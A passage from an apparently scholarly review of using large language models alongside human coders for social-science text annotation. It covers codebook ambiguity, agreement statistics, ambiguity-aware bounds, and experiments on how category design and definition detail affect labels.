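They used all six features to predict disagreement among the humans and, separately, among the models, comparing texts only with others from the same task. The humans disagreed more on longer texts. The models did too, but that estimate could be due to chance, as could every estimate for the other five features.

Nakamura and colleagues suspect that ambiguity depends on where a passage falls relative to the boundary of a particular category. The Maldivian speech was hard to label because the codebook did not specify whether a threat to survival is a security threat. In the parliamentary task, a minister praised a colleague for "campaigning hard for local health care services", and the coders had to decide whether such courtesies count as emotive rhetoric. A reader could not predict either difficulty from the grammar of the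 passage.

This explanation fits the examples, but no one has tested it systematically. The regressions also estimate a single effect for each feature across all tasks, which would hide an effect that exists only in some of them. For example, hedging might make it unclear whether a diplomat is making a threat, but not whether a survey answer mentions taxes.

### One revised codebook

If gaps in the rules cause disagreement, filling them should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with the rules for classifying advice that American officials gave their leaders during Cold War crises. Coders had to decide whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. They disagreed, for example, about an official's remark that with American troops in the country "it is difficult to talk with the rebels".

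Agreement among the three humans rose from about 64% to 82% under a revised codebook, which means all three agreed on about 73 texts in 100, up from about 46. Most recent models also agreed with the humans more, and several reached 77–82%. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse, possibly because such small models could not handle the longer instructions.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. The definition and rules are almost word for word the same in the two codebook versions that Nakamura and colleagues print in their supplement, although they describe the new codebook as having clearer definitions, rules and guidance for mixed cases. The main addition is four example passages, two political and two military, so the examples may explain much of the improvement.

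The humans were also labelling the same texts for a second time, and one of the three authors had revised the codebook. Practice cannot explain the gains by the models, which do not remember earlier texts, or the results from the crowd workers, who each used only one version of the codebook. Ten workers were randomly assigned the old codebook and 12 the new one. On the same 20 texts, Gini impurity was 0.42 among workers using the old codebook and 0.29 among those using the new one. Agreement with the three coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

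The experiment with 64 prompts also suggests that explicit rules for "yes" and "no" help more than a definition does. The rules raised agreement between models and humans by about 3 percentage points, more than any other component, while the definition raised it by about 0.6. However, *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) cites studies in which longer instructions made labels less consistent.

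Coders can easily reach perfect agreement using a bad rule. If "climate security" were defined as any speech containing the word "security", careful coders would always agree, but the category would include speeches about social security and miss the Maldivian speech.

### When a model and a human disagree

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label is not necessarily an error. They argue that models disagree with people about as often as people disagree with one another, that both kinds of disagreement concentrate in the same texts, and that clearer rules reduce both. Ambiguity would explain all three patterns. They go further and conclude that label quality gives researchers little reason to prefer human coders.

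The evidence for similar rates of disagreement is weaker because the three coders did not train together or practise on shared examples. Coders who first label a batch and settle their differences would probably agree more often, which would set a higher standard for the models. Nakamura and colleagues object that such sessions give people information that the models never receive. That objection is fair if the aim is to compare how well people and models follow written instructions, but a team choosing between a model and its own trained assistants needs to see how the model compares with trained coders.

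The codebooks raise a similar worry. Most studies had not published their instructions, so ChatGPT 5.5 drafted the main parts of each codebook from the published article and the authors made small corrections. Instructions with too little detail could cause disagreement among people who would have agreed under the original ones, and text written by a GPT model might suit other GPT models.

Nakamura and colleagues addressed both worries by repeating the test on three tasks with codebooks that other researchers had written. When manifesto sentences were sorted into economic policy, social policy or neither, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.45 with one another, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had about 0.44 with those coders. For nostalgia in manifestos, GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.54 with the original coders, who had 0.56 with one another. For 12 categories of political violence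 in Pakistan, the two models matched the original labels better (0.64 and 0.67) than the three authors did (0.46). In all three tasks, the models disagreed with one another more on texts that the authors also disagreed about.

So the result does not depend on reconstructed codebooks, at least for strong models. Several weaker models fell short of human agreement on these tasks. Models also fell short in some other fields. In the ethnographic study, for example, they did poorly on singing in unison, even though people agreed almost perfectly about it.

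Texts that divide human readers often divide models too, which is solid evidence that these texts are difficult for both. But difficult texts are not always ambiguous: a sarcastic remark may have one correct label that many readers miss, and it would divide both groups just as an ambiguous text would. To determine whether a text is ambiguous, someone has to read it against the labeling rule and decide whether more than one label is defensible.

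Similar agreement rates also do not show that people and models apply the same rule. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), kappa was 0.52 between a model and a human annotator and 0.54 between two humans. The paper takes this as a sign that the distinction is hard for everyone, but the figures could be just as close if the model and the people had trouble with different texts.

Suppose two people disagree on 10 of 100 speeches, and a model agrees with each of them on 90. If there are only two labels, the model must contradict both people on exactly five speeches. Those five may be ordinary errors if they are spread across parties, but if they all come from one party, the model is probably treating that party differently. The agreement rates would be the same in both cases.

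People and models can also share a mistake. Pita describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Pita argues that agreement shows reliability, meaning that different annotators reach the same label, but doesn't show whether they are measuring the right thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes the same point about repeated runs of one model.

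When human readers disagree about a text, a single human label cannot show that a model's label is wrong. The model may still be wrong, and it may make errors that people do not make.

### What to use as the truth

Researchers usually resolve disagreement among annotators by majority vote. In the 14 tasks, comparing models with the majority label of the three humans, rather than with each human separately, raised alpha by an average of 0.08. Taking the majority label of the models raised it by 0.07. Voting raises agreement partly by cancelling out slips, but it can also discard a minority reading that the codebook allows.

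Some researchers object to choosing labels by majority vote. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a phrase can be acceptable in one group and offensive in another, so the majority label may just be the larger group's view. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes treating disagreement as evidence that several interpretations coexist. Under this approach, a model has to predict the proportion of annotators who give each answer for a text, such as 20% saying yes.

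A model can predict exactly how much people disagree about a text but be wrong about which label most of them would choose. As *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes, this happens if 20% of people would call a post offensive and the model predicts 80%. According to the same paper, training tends to push models towards the majority label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research finding that the spread of models' labels only partly matches human disagreement, and that the match varies between models.

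Whether to keep a single label or the proportion of annotators who chose each label should depend on the category. Whether a ritual included dancing is a question of fact, so an annotator who missed the dancing made a mistake. The proportion is worth keeping for offensive jokes, because whether a joke is offensive depends partly on who hears it. Researchers invented the category of climate security, so they can decide what belongs in it, and adding annotators will not settle a case they leave undecided.

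### Reporting a range of results

For texts that remain ambiguous after revision, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds. Instead of forcing a label on each ambiguous text, the researcher calculates the lowest and highest results that the defensible labels allow. For the share of texts in a category, this is simple:

lowest share = clear yes / all texts

highest share = (clear yes + ambiguous) / all texts

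Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches about climate change, half from great powers and half from small island states, and wants to know which group more often treats it as a security threat.

| | Great powers | Island states |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 500 | 500 |
| Clear yes | 130 | 90 |
| Ambiguous | 40 | 80 |
| Lowest share | 26% | 18% |
| Highest share | 34% | 34% |

A model that had to choose yes or no might label half of the ambiguous speeches in each group yes. The shares labeled yes would then be 30% for great powers and 26% for the other group, and the researcher would report that great powers do it more, by four points. The true difference could be anywhere from −8 points (26 − 34) to +16 points (34 − 18), depending on how one reads the ambiguous speeches. A larger collection with the same proportions would have the same range.

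To avoid having people read every speech, the method uses disagreement among models as a first estimate of which speeches are ambiguous, then corrects it with a random sample that people read. Suppose that, based on the models' votes, 240 of the 1,000 speeches are clearly yes and 70 are ambiguous, so the share of yes speeches lies between 24% and 31%. People then read 200 speeches, so each one represents five. They find four fewer clear yes cases in this sample than the models' votes indicated, and six more speeches that are either clearly yes or ambiguous. The lower total falls by 4 × 5 = 20, from 240 to 220, and the upper total rises by 6 × 5 = 30, from 310 to 340, so the corrected range is 22% to 34%. This range also needs a margin for sampling error, because a different sample of 200 speeches would give slightly different corrections.

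The same idea works for regressions. A coefficient in an ordinary linear regression is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so when the labels are the outcomes, changing one text's label from no to yes raises or lowers the coefficient by a known amount. To find the highest coefficient, the researcher labels each ambiguous text yes if that raises the coefficient and no if it lowers it. The opposite choices give the lowest possible coefficient.

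Nakamura and colleagues applied this to 4,525 passages about climate change from speeches at the UN General Assembly. The original study had found that the Security Council's five permanent members were more likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue, and that small island states were less likely. The three authors read 200 passages under a refined codebook and judged 24 of them ambiguous, which was enough to make the direction of an estimated effect uncertain. Two standard analyses, one using the models' labels directly and one correcting them against human labels, gave much narrower ranges because both assume every passage has a single correct label.

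The bounds are probably too wide, however. They are calculated as if each ambiguous text could be labeled either way independently of the others, so the highest estimate might count a threat to survival as a security threat when France mentions it but not when the Maldives does, even though the rule, read consistently, applies equally to both. The range also depends on who decides which texts are ambiguous. One of the three authors made the final decision on every disputed passage, and someone stricter about what counts as ambiguous would have produced a narrower range.

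A researcher could instead write down the two or three readings that cause most of the disagreement, such as counting or not counting threats to survival, and label the whole collection under each. If the great powers ranked higher under every reading, the ambiguity would not affect that conclusion.

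## What makes a category easy or hard to apply

The Maldivian speech was hard to label because the codebook left unclear whether threats to survival count as "climate security". Such unclear cases are far more common in some categories than in others. Nearly everyone can tell whether a news story is about sport, but both people and models have trouble deciding whether one is about the economy. The main cause seems to be overlap with neighbouring categories. Categories that depend on a writer's purpose also tend to be harder to apply than those with tell-tale words, but a category can be rare and still be very easy to apply.

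### From a loose idea to a written rule

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels between an idea and the data. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "protest". A researcher picks one of these meanings and defines it explicitly to produce the systematised concept. The indicator is the procedure for scoring cases, which in text annotation is the set of written rules in the codebook. Applying these rules produces the scores, which here are the labels. Researchers also work back up the levels, for instance when they revise a rule after seeing strange labels.

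Some concepts, such as "triangle", mean the same to everyone and leave researchers almost no choice of definition, but scholars have long disagreed about what "democracy" means. Adcock and Collier warn researchers against insisting that their definition is what the word really means, and against stopping at a one-sentence definition. In their account, labels are valid if they capture the definition the researcher chose, and whether another definition would have been better is a separate question.

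Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, show how far the choices can diverge. They compared four codebooks that political scientists and computer scientists use to find protests in text:

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest protest | "a large number" of people | three people | one person, by implication | no limit |
| Violence by protesters | included | excluded | separate subclass, "riot" | included |
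| Online protest | probably excluded | excluded | not mentioned | included |
| Labour strikes | included | excluded | subclass of protest | not recorded, for lack of resources |

A report that angry youths smashed shop windows would therefore get different labels under different codebooks, all of them correct. Codebooks also differ in which events they group together. Halterman and Keith noted in earlier work that the Pakistani codebook separates riots from violent political demonstrations, while CAMEO puts both under "riot".

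Halterman and Keith distinguish labelling errors caused by an incomplete definition (conceptualisation errors) from those caused by misapplying an adequate one (operationalisation errors). Human annotators often expose gaps early by asking, for example, whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people a protest needs. A model given the same incomplete definition usually returns a label without asking. The distinction assumes that a complete codebook would give every text one right label, so it doesn't suit categories such as offensive jokes.

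### Seventeen news topics

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains a list of news topics that Reuters, the Associated Press and other agencies use. The list has 17 top-level topics and more than 1,000 in all. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had GPT-4o label news articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian with one top-level topic each. They then picked about 1,200 articles, roughly the same number for each topic GPT-4o had assigned, and had a person label them. A second person labelled 339 of these.

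Overall, the model did about as well as the people. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 between the two people, and 0.69 and 0.75 between GPT-4o and each of them. But agreement varied enormously by topic, in three patterns:

- **Everyone agreed.** Alpha was above 0.90 for sport and for weather.
- **Nobody agreed much.** It averaged only 0.43 for economy, business and finance, which caused trouble for the people as well as the model.
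- **The people agreed with each other more than with the model.** This happened for religion, for lifestyle and leisure, and for society.

The category descriptions that Kuzman and Ljubešić gave to both the people and the model help explain the differences. Weather covers forecasts, weather phenomena and warnings, and few other stories use the same vocabulary. Sport is much broader, but its description specifies how to label some topics that people might disagree about. For example, drug use in sport counts as sport, while exercise and fitness belong to lifestyle.

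The economy description covers companies, products, services, "any kind of industries" and utilities such as electricity, so it overlaps with almost every other topic. It also includes employment statistics, although unemployment belongs to labour. The paper's small classifier, trained on GPT-4o's labels, often labelled economy stories about sales of technology products as science and technology, and those about electricity infrastructure as environment. Both labels are reasonable. An article could get only one label, and the descriptions gave no rule for choosing when two of them fit.

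Lifestyle and society also have unclear boundaries. Public holidays belong to lifestyle, religious holidays to religion and festivals to arts. Marriage belongs to society, but weddings belong to human interest. The two people may have agreed on such cases because they shared a sense of what a story was mainly about. They could also look up a subject in the IPTC's list of narrower topics, which GPT-4o did not have. If they did, the model's difficulty would come partly from missing information.

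The evidence for this third pattern is thin, however. The 339 articles were spread over 17 topics, or about 20 per topic, so a few labels could change a topic's alpha considerably. Religion is the most doubtful example. The small classifier was trained on topic labels that came entirely from GPT-4o, yet its F1 for religion on the full set of human labels was above 0.89, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have applied that category badly. Lifestyle is a more convincing example, since the classifier's F1 there was only about 0.6.

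Some of the remaining disagreement came from the reference labels. When the first annotator labelled the 339 articles again, the new labels matched the old ones with an alpha of only 0.80, compared with 0.93 for GPT-4o's two attempts. Even a perfect model would fall noticeably short of full agreement with labels that unstable. This may be one reason why a newer model did not help much. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) ranked ten systems on 14 test sets, including the Croatian and Slovenian news articles, and GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29 and GPT-4o 2.36. Both models are now old, and these averages also cover tasks other than news topics.

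### Overlap and the number of options

With k categories, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that an annotator could confuse, which is 3 pairs for three categories and 136 for the 17 news topics. Most of the 136 pairs, such as weather and religion, are easy to tell apart. Adding a category makes labeling harder mainly when the new category is similar to an existing one.

Replacing a broad category with several narrow ones can reduce overlap, but it also creates more pairs of categories to tell apart. Kuzman and Ljubešić suggest using the IPTC's narrower topics but acknowledge that having so many creates another difficulty. One could also merge topics that annotators keep confusing, but the labels would then be less detailed.

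The effect of the number of labels alone is hard to isolate. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested models on three sentiment labels, eight genres of web text, 17 news topics and 22 policy topics. Most of the LLMs matched or beat a specially trained classifier on sentiment, but the trained classifiers beat most LLMs on the other tasks. The larger number of labels could explain this, but so could other differences between the tasks. The researchers suspect that genre is the hardest task, despite having only eight labels, because a reader has to work out the author's purpose from the whole text. They attribute the trained classifiers' advantage to label sets that follow specific guidelines, which general knowledge of the language does not cover. In the ethnographic study, the odds of detecting features with several options were also much lower, but those features may have been harder in other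 ways too.

Three categories are enough to cause serious trouble if they overlap. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, studied evaluative language in TED talks, which are short public lectures by experts. Annotators first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they sorted it into Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (an evaluation of people's behaviour or character) or Appreciation (an evaluation of things). Twenty-four linguistics students labelled 22 talks, with two students per talk. A senior researcher labelled 440 of the sentences, and those labels served as the reference for three models. The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha:

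| | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B with the researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large with the researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All of these figures are poor. One speaker said, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this Appreciation, presumably because a year is a thing rather than a person, and another labelled it Judgement, perhaps because "weird" often describes people. Students could choose more than one category, but the guidelines also did not specify whether to label what a sentence implies or only what it states. For example, "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled" mentions a sign of happiness and implies that the woman is brave.

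Judgement was the hardest category for the students and for two of the three models. The models also had their own bias toward Affect. They found 84–90% of the Affect sentences but only 16–22% of the Judgement sentences, and they often labelled Judgement and Appreciation as Affect. A researcher who counted the models' labels would overestimate how often TED speakers talk about their feelings.

Imamovic and colleagues also found that agreement varied with the subject of the talk. The students' alpha for Judgement ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 across 11 subjects. But each subject had only two talks and its own few students, whose English and interest in the work varied, so the differences could easily reflect who did the labelling. In psychology, for example, the students agreed especially poorly with each other, yet it was one of the two subjects where they and the researcher agreed best on Affect.

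### Ordered grades

Some categories are steps on a scale, such as sentiment from very negative to very positive. Neighbouring steps overlap, since nobody can say exactly where "negative" ends and "very negative" begins. But a mistake of one step is usually less serious than confusing two unrelated topics.

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had 33 people, most of them academics, rate sentences on four five-point scales. Seven models did the same, one of them with two different prompts. Each scale had its own 25 sentences, so differences between the scales may come partly from the sentences. These are the average alphas within each group:

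| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sentiment may have been easy to label because many of the sentences were blunt, such as one about hating everything about a product. The people labeling political leaning came from 18 European countries and may have had different scales in mind. The researchers intended a sentence calling universal healthcare essential to be "strongly left-leaning", although many European conservatives would agree with it. The models may have agreed more with each other because they had learned similar conventions from similar text.

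High agreement among models can also hide a shared bias. The models' average rating for emotional intensity was 3.19, compared with 3.44 for human raters. This gap would arise if the models rated a quarter of the sentences one grade too low. In that case, a researcher who counted every sentence rated 4 or 5 as "intense" could misclassify up to 25 in 100. The bias varied by model. GPT-4 averaged 3.43, almost the same as the human raters, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.00.

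The low alpha for sarcasm exaggerates the disagreement. Most of the ratings were high, and when ratings vary so little, a few one-grade differences are enough to lower alpha substantially. Llama 3.1's ratings, for instance, had an average of 4.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so it must have given nearly every sentence a 4.

Many of the sentences were also ambiguous without context. Neither a person nor a model can tell from the words alone whether "You've really outdone yourself this time" is sarcasm or sincere praise. The posts in Haman's ContentBench were chosen for having clear labels, but many cheap models still missed the sarcasm, so those errors were due to the models rather than ambiguity in the posts.

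### Catch-all classes

A list of categories often ends with "other", "unclear" or "none of these". Such a category has no content of its own, so an annotator has to rule out every other category to use it correctly. It also tends to collect texts that have nothing in common.

Leaving out a "do not know" option can inflate the counts for other categories. In the news-topic study, the human annotator could mark an article "do not know" and did so for about 4% of them. GPT-4o's prompt included the instruction "Always provide a label, even if you are not sure", so it gave each of these articles one of the 17 topics. Kuzman and Ljubešić removed the articles before scoring the model, which is reasonable for a test of topic labelling. In ordinary use, though, the articles would stay in the data, and each would add to the count for some topic.

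A class for doubtful cases helps only if annotators agree on what counts as doubtful. Imamovic and colleagues included an "ambiguous" class for sentences that might belong to more than one category. They found no overlap in the sentences classified that way, so every measure of agreement for the class was zero. A researcher could not have used it to find the difficult sentences. Naming the specific situation, such as "mentions a threat to survival but no military threat", would probably work better because an annotator can check that against the text.

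### Explicit and interpretive categories

Difficulty can vary a lot within one task, such as identifying the sources in news stories. In *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026) gave 13 models 43 news stories and asked them to find every statement that came from a source. For each statement, the models also had to give the source's type, name and title, and the source justification, which is the text explaining why the reporter included that source. The models chose the type from six categories, such as named person, document or anonymous source. The other answers were names or passages taken from the story.

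| | Lowest of 13 models | Highest of 13 models | Agreement between two students (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the statement | 62% | 84% | 0.95 |
| Type of source | 88% | 93% | 0.96 |
| Name | 80% | 90% | 0.98 |
| Title | 80% | 89% | 0.97 |
| Justification | 28% | 56% | 0.88 |

Names and titles have a standard form and usually appear near the quotation, while a justification can take any form and appear anywhere in the story. The better models found the justification when it was attached to the source's name, such as a clause saying that an organisation "studies the issue" of voting rights. They tended to miss it when it was in another paragraph or when the reader had to infer the connection. Three models returned nothing for a statement about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, although the story explained that the statement came from an email that The New York Times had seen.

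The scores for type, name and title are probably too favourable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 62% of the statements but scored 92% on type, so the type score must leave out the statements it missed. The missed statements included harder cases, such as "Several of them said", where the source is an unnamed group. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most statements and had the lowest scores for name and title, perhaps because it described more of the difficult ones. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Vincent and colleagues turned off their reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models can do before answering. Current models may do better on justifications.

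*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast in American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Deciding whether an article was really about mpox was easy. Every model reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.80, and a simple program based only on which words occur reached 0.90. Identifying seven frames, or ways of presenting the issue, such as blaming a failure of public health, was harder. The word-based program's average kappa fell to 0.28, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.63.

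### Separating people's difficulties from models' difficulties

Two coders labelled 100 of the mpox articles for frames, discussed their disagreements and labelled them again. Their first attempt shows which frames were hard to apply from the written definitions, and the second shows what discussion added. The table gives the kappa between the coders in each round, and between Claude and the first author's final labels:

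| Frame | Share of articles | Coders, round 1 | Coders, round 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
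| Epidemic preparedness | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Rarity did not make a frame hard for Claude, which did best on two of the three rarest frames and worst on the two most common. Weather was also easy in the news-topic study, although it made up less than 1% of a random sample. An LLM that works from a definition doesn't need many examples from the researcher's data, unlike a classifier that learns from labelled articles. BERT, an older kind of language model trained that way, had a kappa of 0 on global relations, which appeared in only 10% of articles. Rarity still makes a score less certain because the score is based on few examples, such as the nine human-interest stories among the 100 articles. It also lowers precision if the rate of false alarms stays the same.

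The last three frames in the table were hard for everyone at first. The definition of epidemic preparedness covers both calls for aggressive action and resistance to it, and the one for broader health issues ranges from COVID-19 to climate change. When people following a definition disagree this much, the definition is the first thing to check. The coders improved through discussion, which suggests that they settled questions the codebook had left open. Claude took no part in the discussions, and its scores on these frames were close to the coders' first-round scores. Kunjar and colleagues tried to teach models the coders' understanding through further training and human feedback, mainly with a small Llama model, but this brought little improvement.

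The coders agreed fairly well on the sexual stigma and transmission frame from the start, but Claude reached only 0.47, and even the word-based program did better, with 0.55. This is probably because the models applied the frame too readily. The two open LLMs in the study produced many false positives across the frames, and much of the mpox coverage mentioned how the disease spread among gay and bisexual men, while the coders had agreed to count a frame only when it was explicitly present. If Claude made the same mistake, a better definition of the frame might help less than a few examples of articles that mention transmission in passing.

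Source justification also seems to be difficult only for models, since the students' alpha was 0.88 and no model got above 56%, but the students had practised on other articles and corrected their misunderstandings together, while the models had only the written instructions. Some of the conventions the students learned may be hard to guess. For example, one story about restoring voting rights to people with felony convictions quoted a man named King. The reference justification was a sentence about when he would first be able to vote, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned a phrase describing him as a former felon who had regained his voting rights. Vincent and colleagues marked this as wrong, but it is a good explanation of why a reporter would quote him.

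## Whether a fuller definition improves the labels

In the source-justification task, students learned conventions in training that nobody had written down for the models. The obvious remedy is to give the models fuller instructions, and several experiments have tested this by changing only the instructions while keeping the texts fixed. Fuller instructions usually improve the labels if they settle cases that the model would otherwise get wrong. Extra text that doesn't settle any cases makes little difference to a strong model, and weak models sometimes do worse with longer instructions.

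### One category at four levels of detail

PLOVER is a scheme for coding political events in the news, in which each label describes what one party (the source) did to another (the target). He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, adapted its codebook for language models. One of its 15 categories is AID, shown here at four levels of detail in condensed wording:

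| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Name only | AID |
| One-sentence definition | The source provides material aid to the target. |
| Rules added | Peacekeepers, workers or observers sent to help count as AID, not MOBILIZE. Promised aid is AGREE. Halted aid is SANCTION. |
| Examples added | "Sent humanitarian supplies" is AID. "Promised aid" and "will provide assistance" are AGREE. |

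If a newspaper reports that a country has sent peacekeepers to help its neighbour, an annotator given only the category names could reasonably choose AID or MOBILIZE, the category for military and police moves that stop short of force. Only the third level of definition makes clear that AID is correct, and the one-sentence definition may even make MOBILIZE more likely, since soldiers are not obviously "material aid".

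### Fifteen kinds of political event

He and colleagues compared three versions of the whole codebook. One had names only, a compact one added short definitions, and an enriched one added both rules and examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two. Four small open models labelled 1,033 news passages. The scores are macro F1 over the 15 categories:

| Model | Names only | Compact | Enriched |
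|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.409 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.526 | 0.587 |
| Average | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 |

Short definitions clearly helped every model. The further gain from rules and examples was about half as large, and for Qwen2.5 it could be close to zero.

The enriched codebook helped mostly with fine distinctions. With names alone, the models separated cooperation from conflict with a macro F1 of 0.893, and the enriched codebook raised this only to 0.914. With the 15 categories grouped into four, it raised the score from 0.597 to 0.808. Many of the finer categories depend on whether an action has happened yet, a convention that the names alone don't convey. If a dissident announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is THREATEN. If he stages it, the label is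 PROTEST, and if he ends it after negotiations, the label is YIELD.

The codebook's rules can produce much better labels than the small models assigned after reading them. An older system scored 0.824 by checking whether a passage implied each of a set of hand-written statements and then following a hand-written decision tree, though it had an advantage because researchers had built it for this coding scheme.

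### Reordering and renaming the entries

The order in which a codebook lists its categories should not affect the labels. When He and colleagues reversed the order for 312 of the passages, on average 21.2% of the labels changed under the enriched codebook and 25.5% under the compact one. Shuffling the enriched codebook's entries changed 18.8% of the labels.

Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5% under the enriched codebook. Changes from right to wrong must therefore have been nearly as common as changes from wrong to right, and each affected at most about 11% of the passages. The other changes were from one wrong label to another. The two versions could give different numbers of protests for a given country, even though a researcher who checked only accuracy would conclude that order was harmless.

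*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found a similar difference in the effects on accuracy and stability for graded scales. Cutting the instructions to a minimum lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points but raised by 48.8 points the rate at which predictions changed when the labels were reordered.

He and colleagues also replaced each category name with a neutral one, such as LABEL_1. The models still scored a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the compact codebook and 0.519 with the enriched one, but only 0.152 with one example per category and no definitions. The models evidently got a good deal of information from the definitions.

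A harsher test paired each category's name with another category's definition. For example, the name AID was given the definition of a threat. A model that followed the codebook should therefore have answered AID to a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree, but one model answered THREATEN. Across prompting methods, weighted F1 was between 0.064 and 0.191, whereas random guessing would be right one time in 15, or 0.067.

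This result may not be a failure to follow the definitions, because the prompts contradicted themselves. The general instructions and some definitions still used the original names, including a rule that a "protest to request" something is PROTEST. A model that answered PROTEST might have been ignoring the new codebook or following that rule. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy cannot show whether a model follows the definitions either, because the usual name and the usual definition lead to the same label.

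All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and are far behind current ones. They may also be unusually sensitive to order.

### Codebooks written for people

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested stronger models on three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. The first is for sorting chat messages from a game about contributing to a common fund into promises and empty talk. The other two are for grading messages from a voting game and from coordination games by the writer's level of strategic thinking. Roughly, a level-0 player does not think about what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

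The shortest prompts reduced the category definitions to a single line, such as an instruction to classify the player's strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3. The longest contained the codebook almost word for word, without details such as payment and software, and ran to 1,000–1,500 words. The researchers tried both with and without the codebook's own worked examples. This is GPT 5.4's accuracy, with the second column calculated from the published gains:

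| Task | One line | One line and examples | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73% | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| Strategic level, voting game | 47% | 85% | 81% | 84% |
| Strategic level, coordination games | 50% | 70% | 81% | 82% |

The paper's headline figure of 82–88% agreement with human annotators comes from the last column. The paper reports that range for all four models it tested, but it fits only GPT 5.4. The other three, GPT 5.4-nano and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, ranged from 68% to 87%.

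The large gain on strategic thinking is unsurprising because the one-line prompt does not explain what the levels mean. For promises, a familiar concept, the full definitions added only one point, which could be due to chance, while the 21 worked examples added at least 14. The model may have learned from the examples where the annotators drew the line between a promise and a vague statement of intent. For the coordination games, the codebook had only five examples for six levels, and adding the full text to those examples still gained about 12 points.

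Çelebi and Penczynski also tested whether length itself matters. They expanded the full codebooks by 50–275% with further explanation, and separately padded them with the same amount of irrelevant text. Neither change made a significant difference for GPT 5.4. Translating the text into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point for every model when the prompt had no examples. Changing the layout of the full codebook also had almost no effect.

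Asking the model to reason before answering did not make up for missing rules, such as a researcher's definition of level 2, which the model cannot deduce from the message. In the voting game, asking for reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy by 11.5 points with the one-line prompt and made no significant difference with the full text.

In the voting game, the two smaller models did best with the full category definitions and little or no background on the game and the theory. GPT 5.4 and the larger Qwen model gained slightly from the background.

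Economics experiments suit a long codebook because the players talk about one game with fixed rules, and a formal theory defines the strategic levels. Çelebi and Penczynski caution that codebooks elsewhere in the social sciences are often sparser, with short definitions and overlapping categories. Layout and wording may matter more for these codebooks because their instructions specify less.

### Definitions that stop a model from answering

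Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, wrote 16 versions of a prompt by varying four things: whether it included definitions, whether its wording was full or concise, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, and whether it asked for an explanation. Three models used these prompts to label toxic comments, rumours and news headlines. Film reviews had no definitions to add, so they needed only eight versions. The models produced 362,928 annotations in total.

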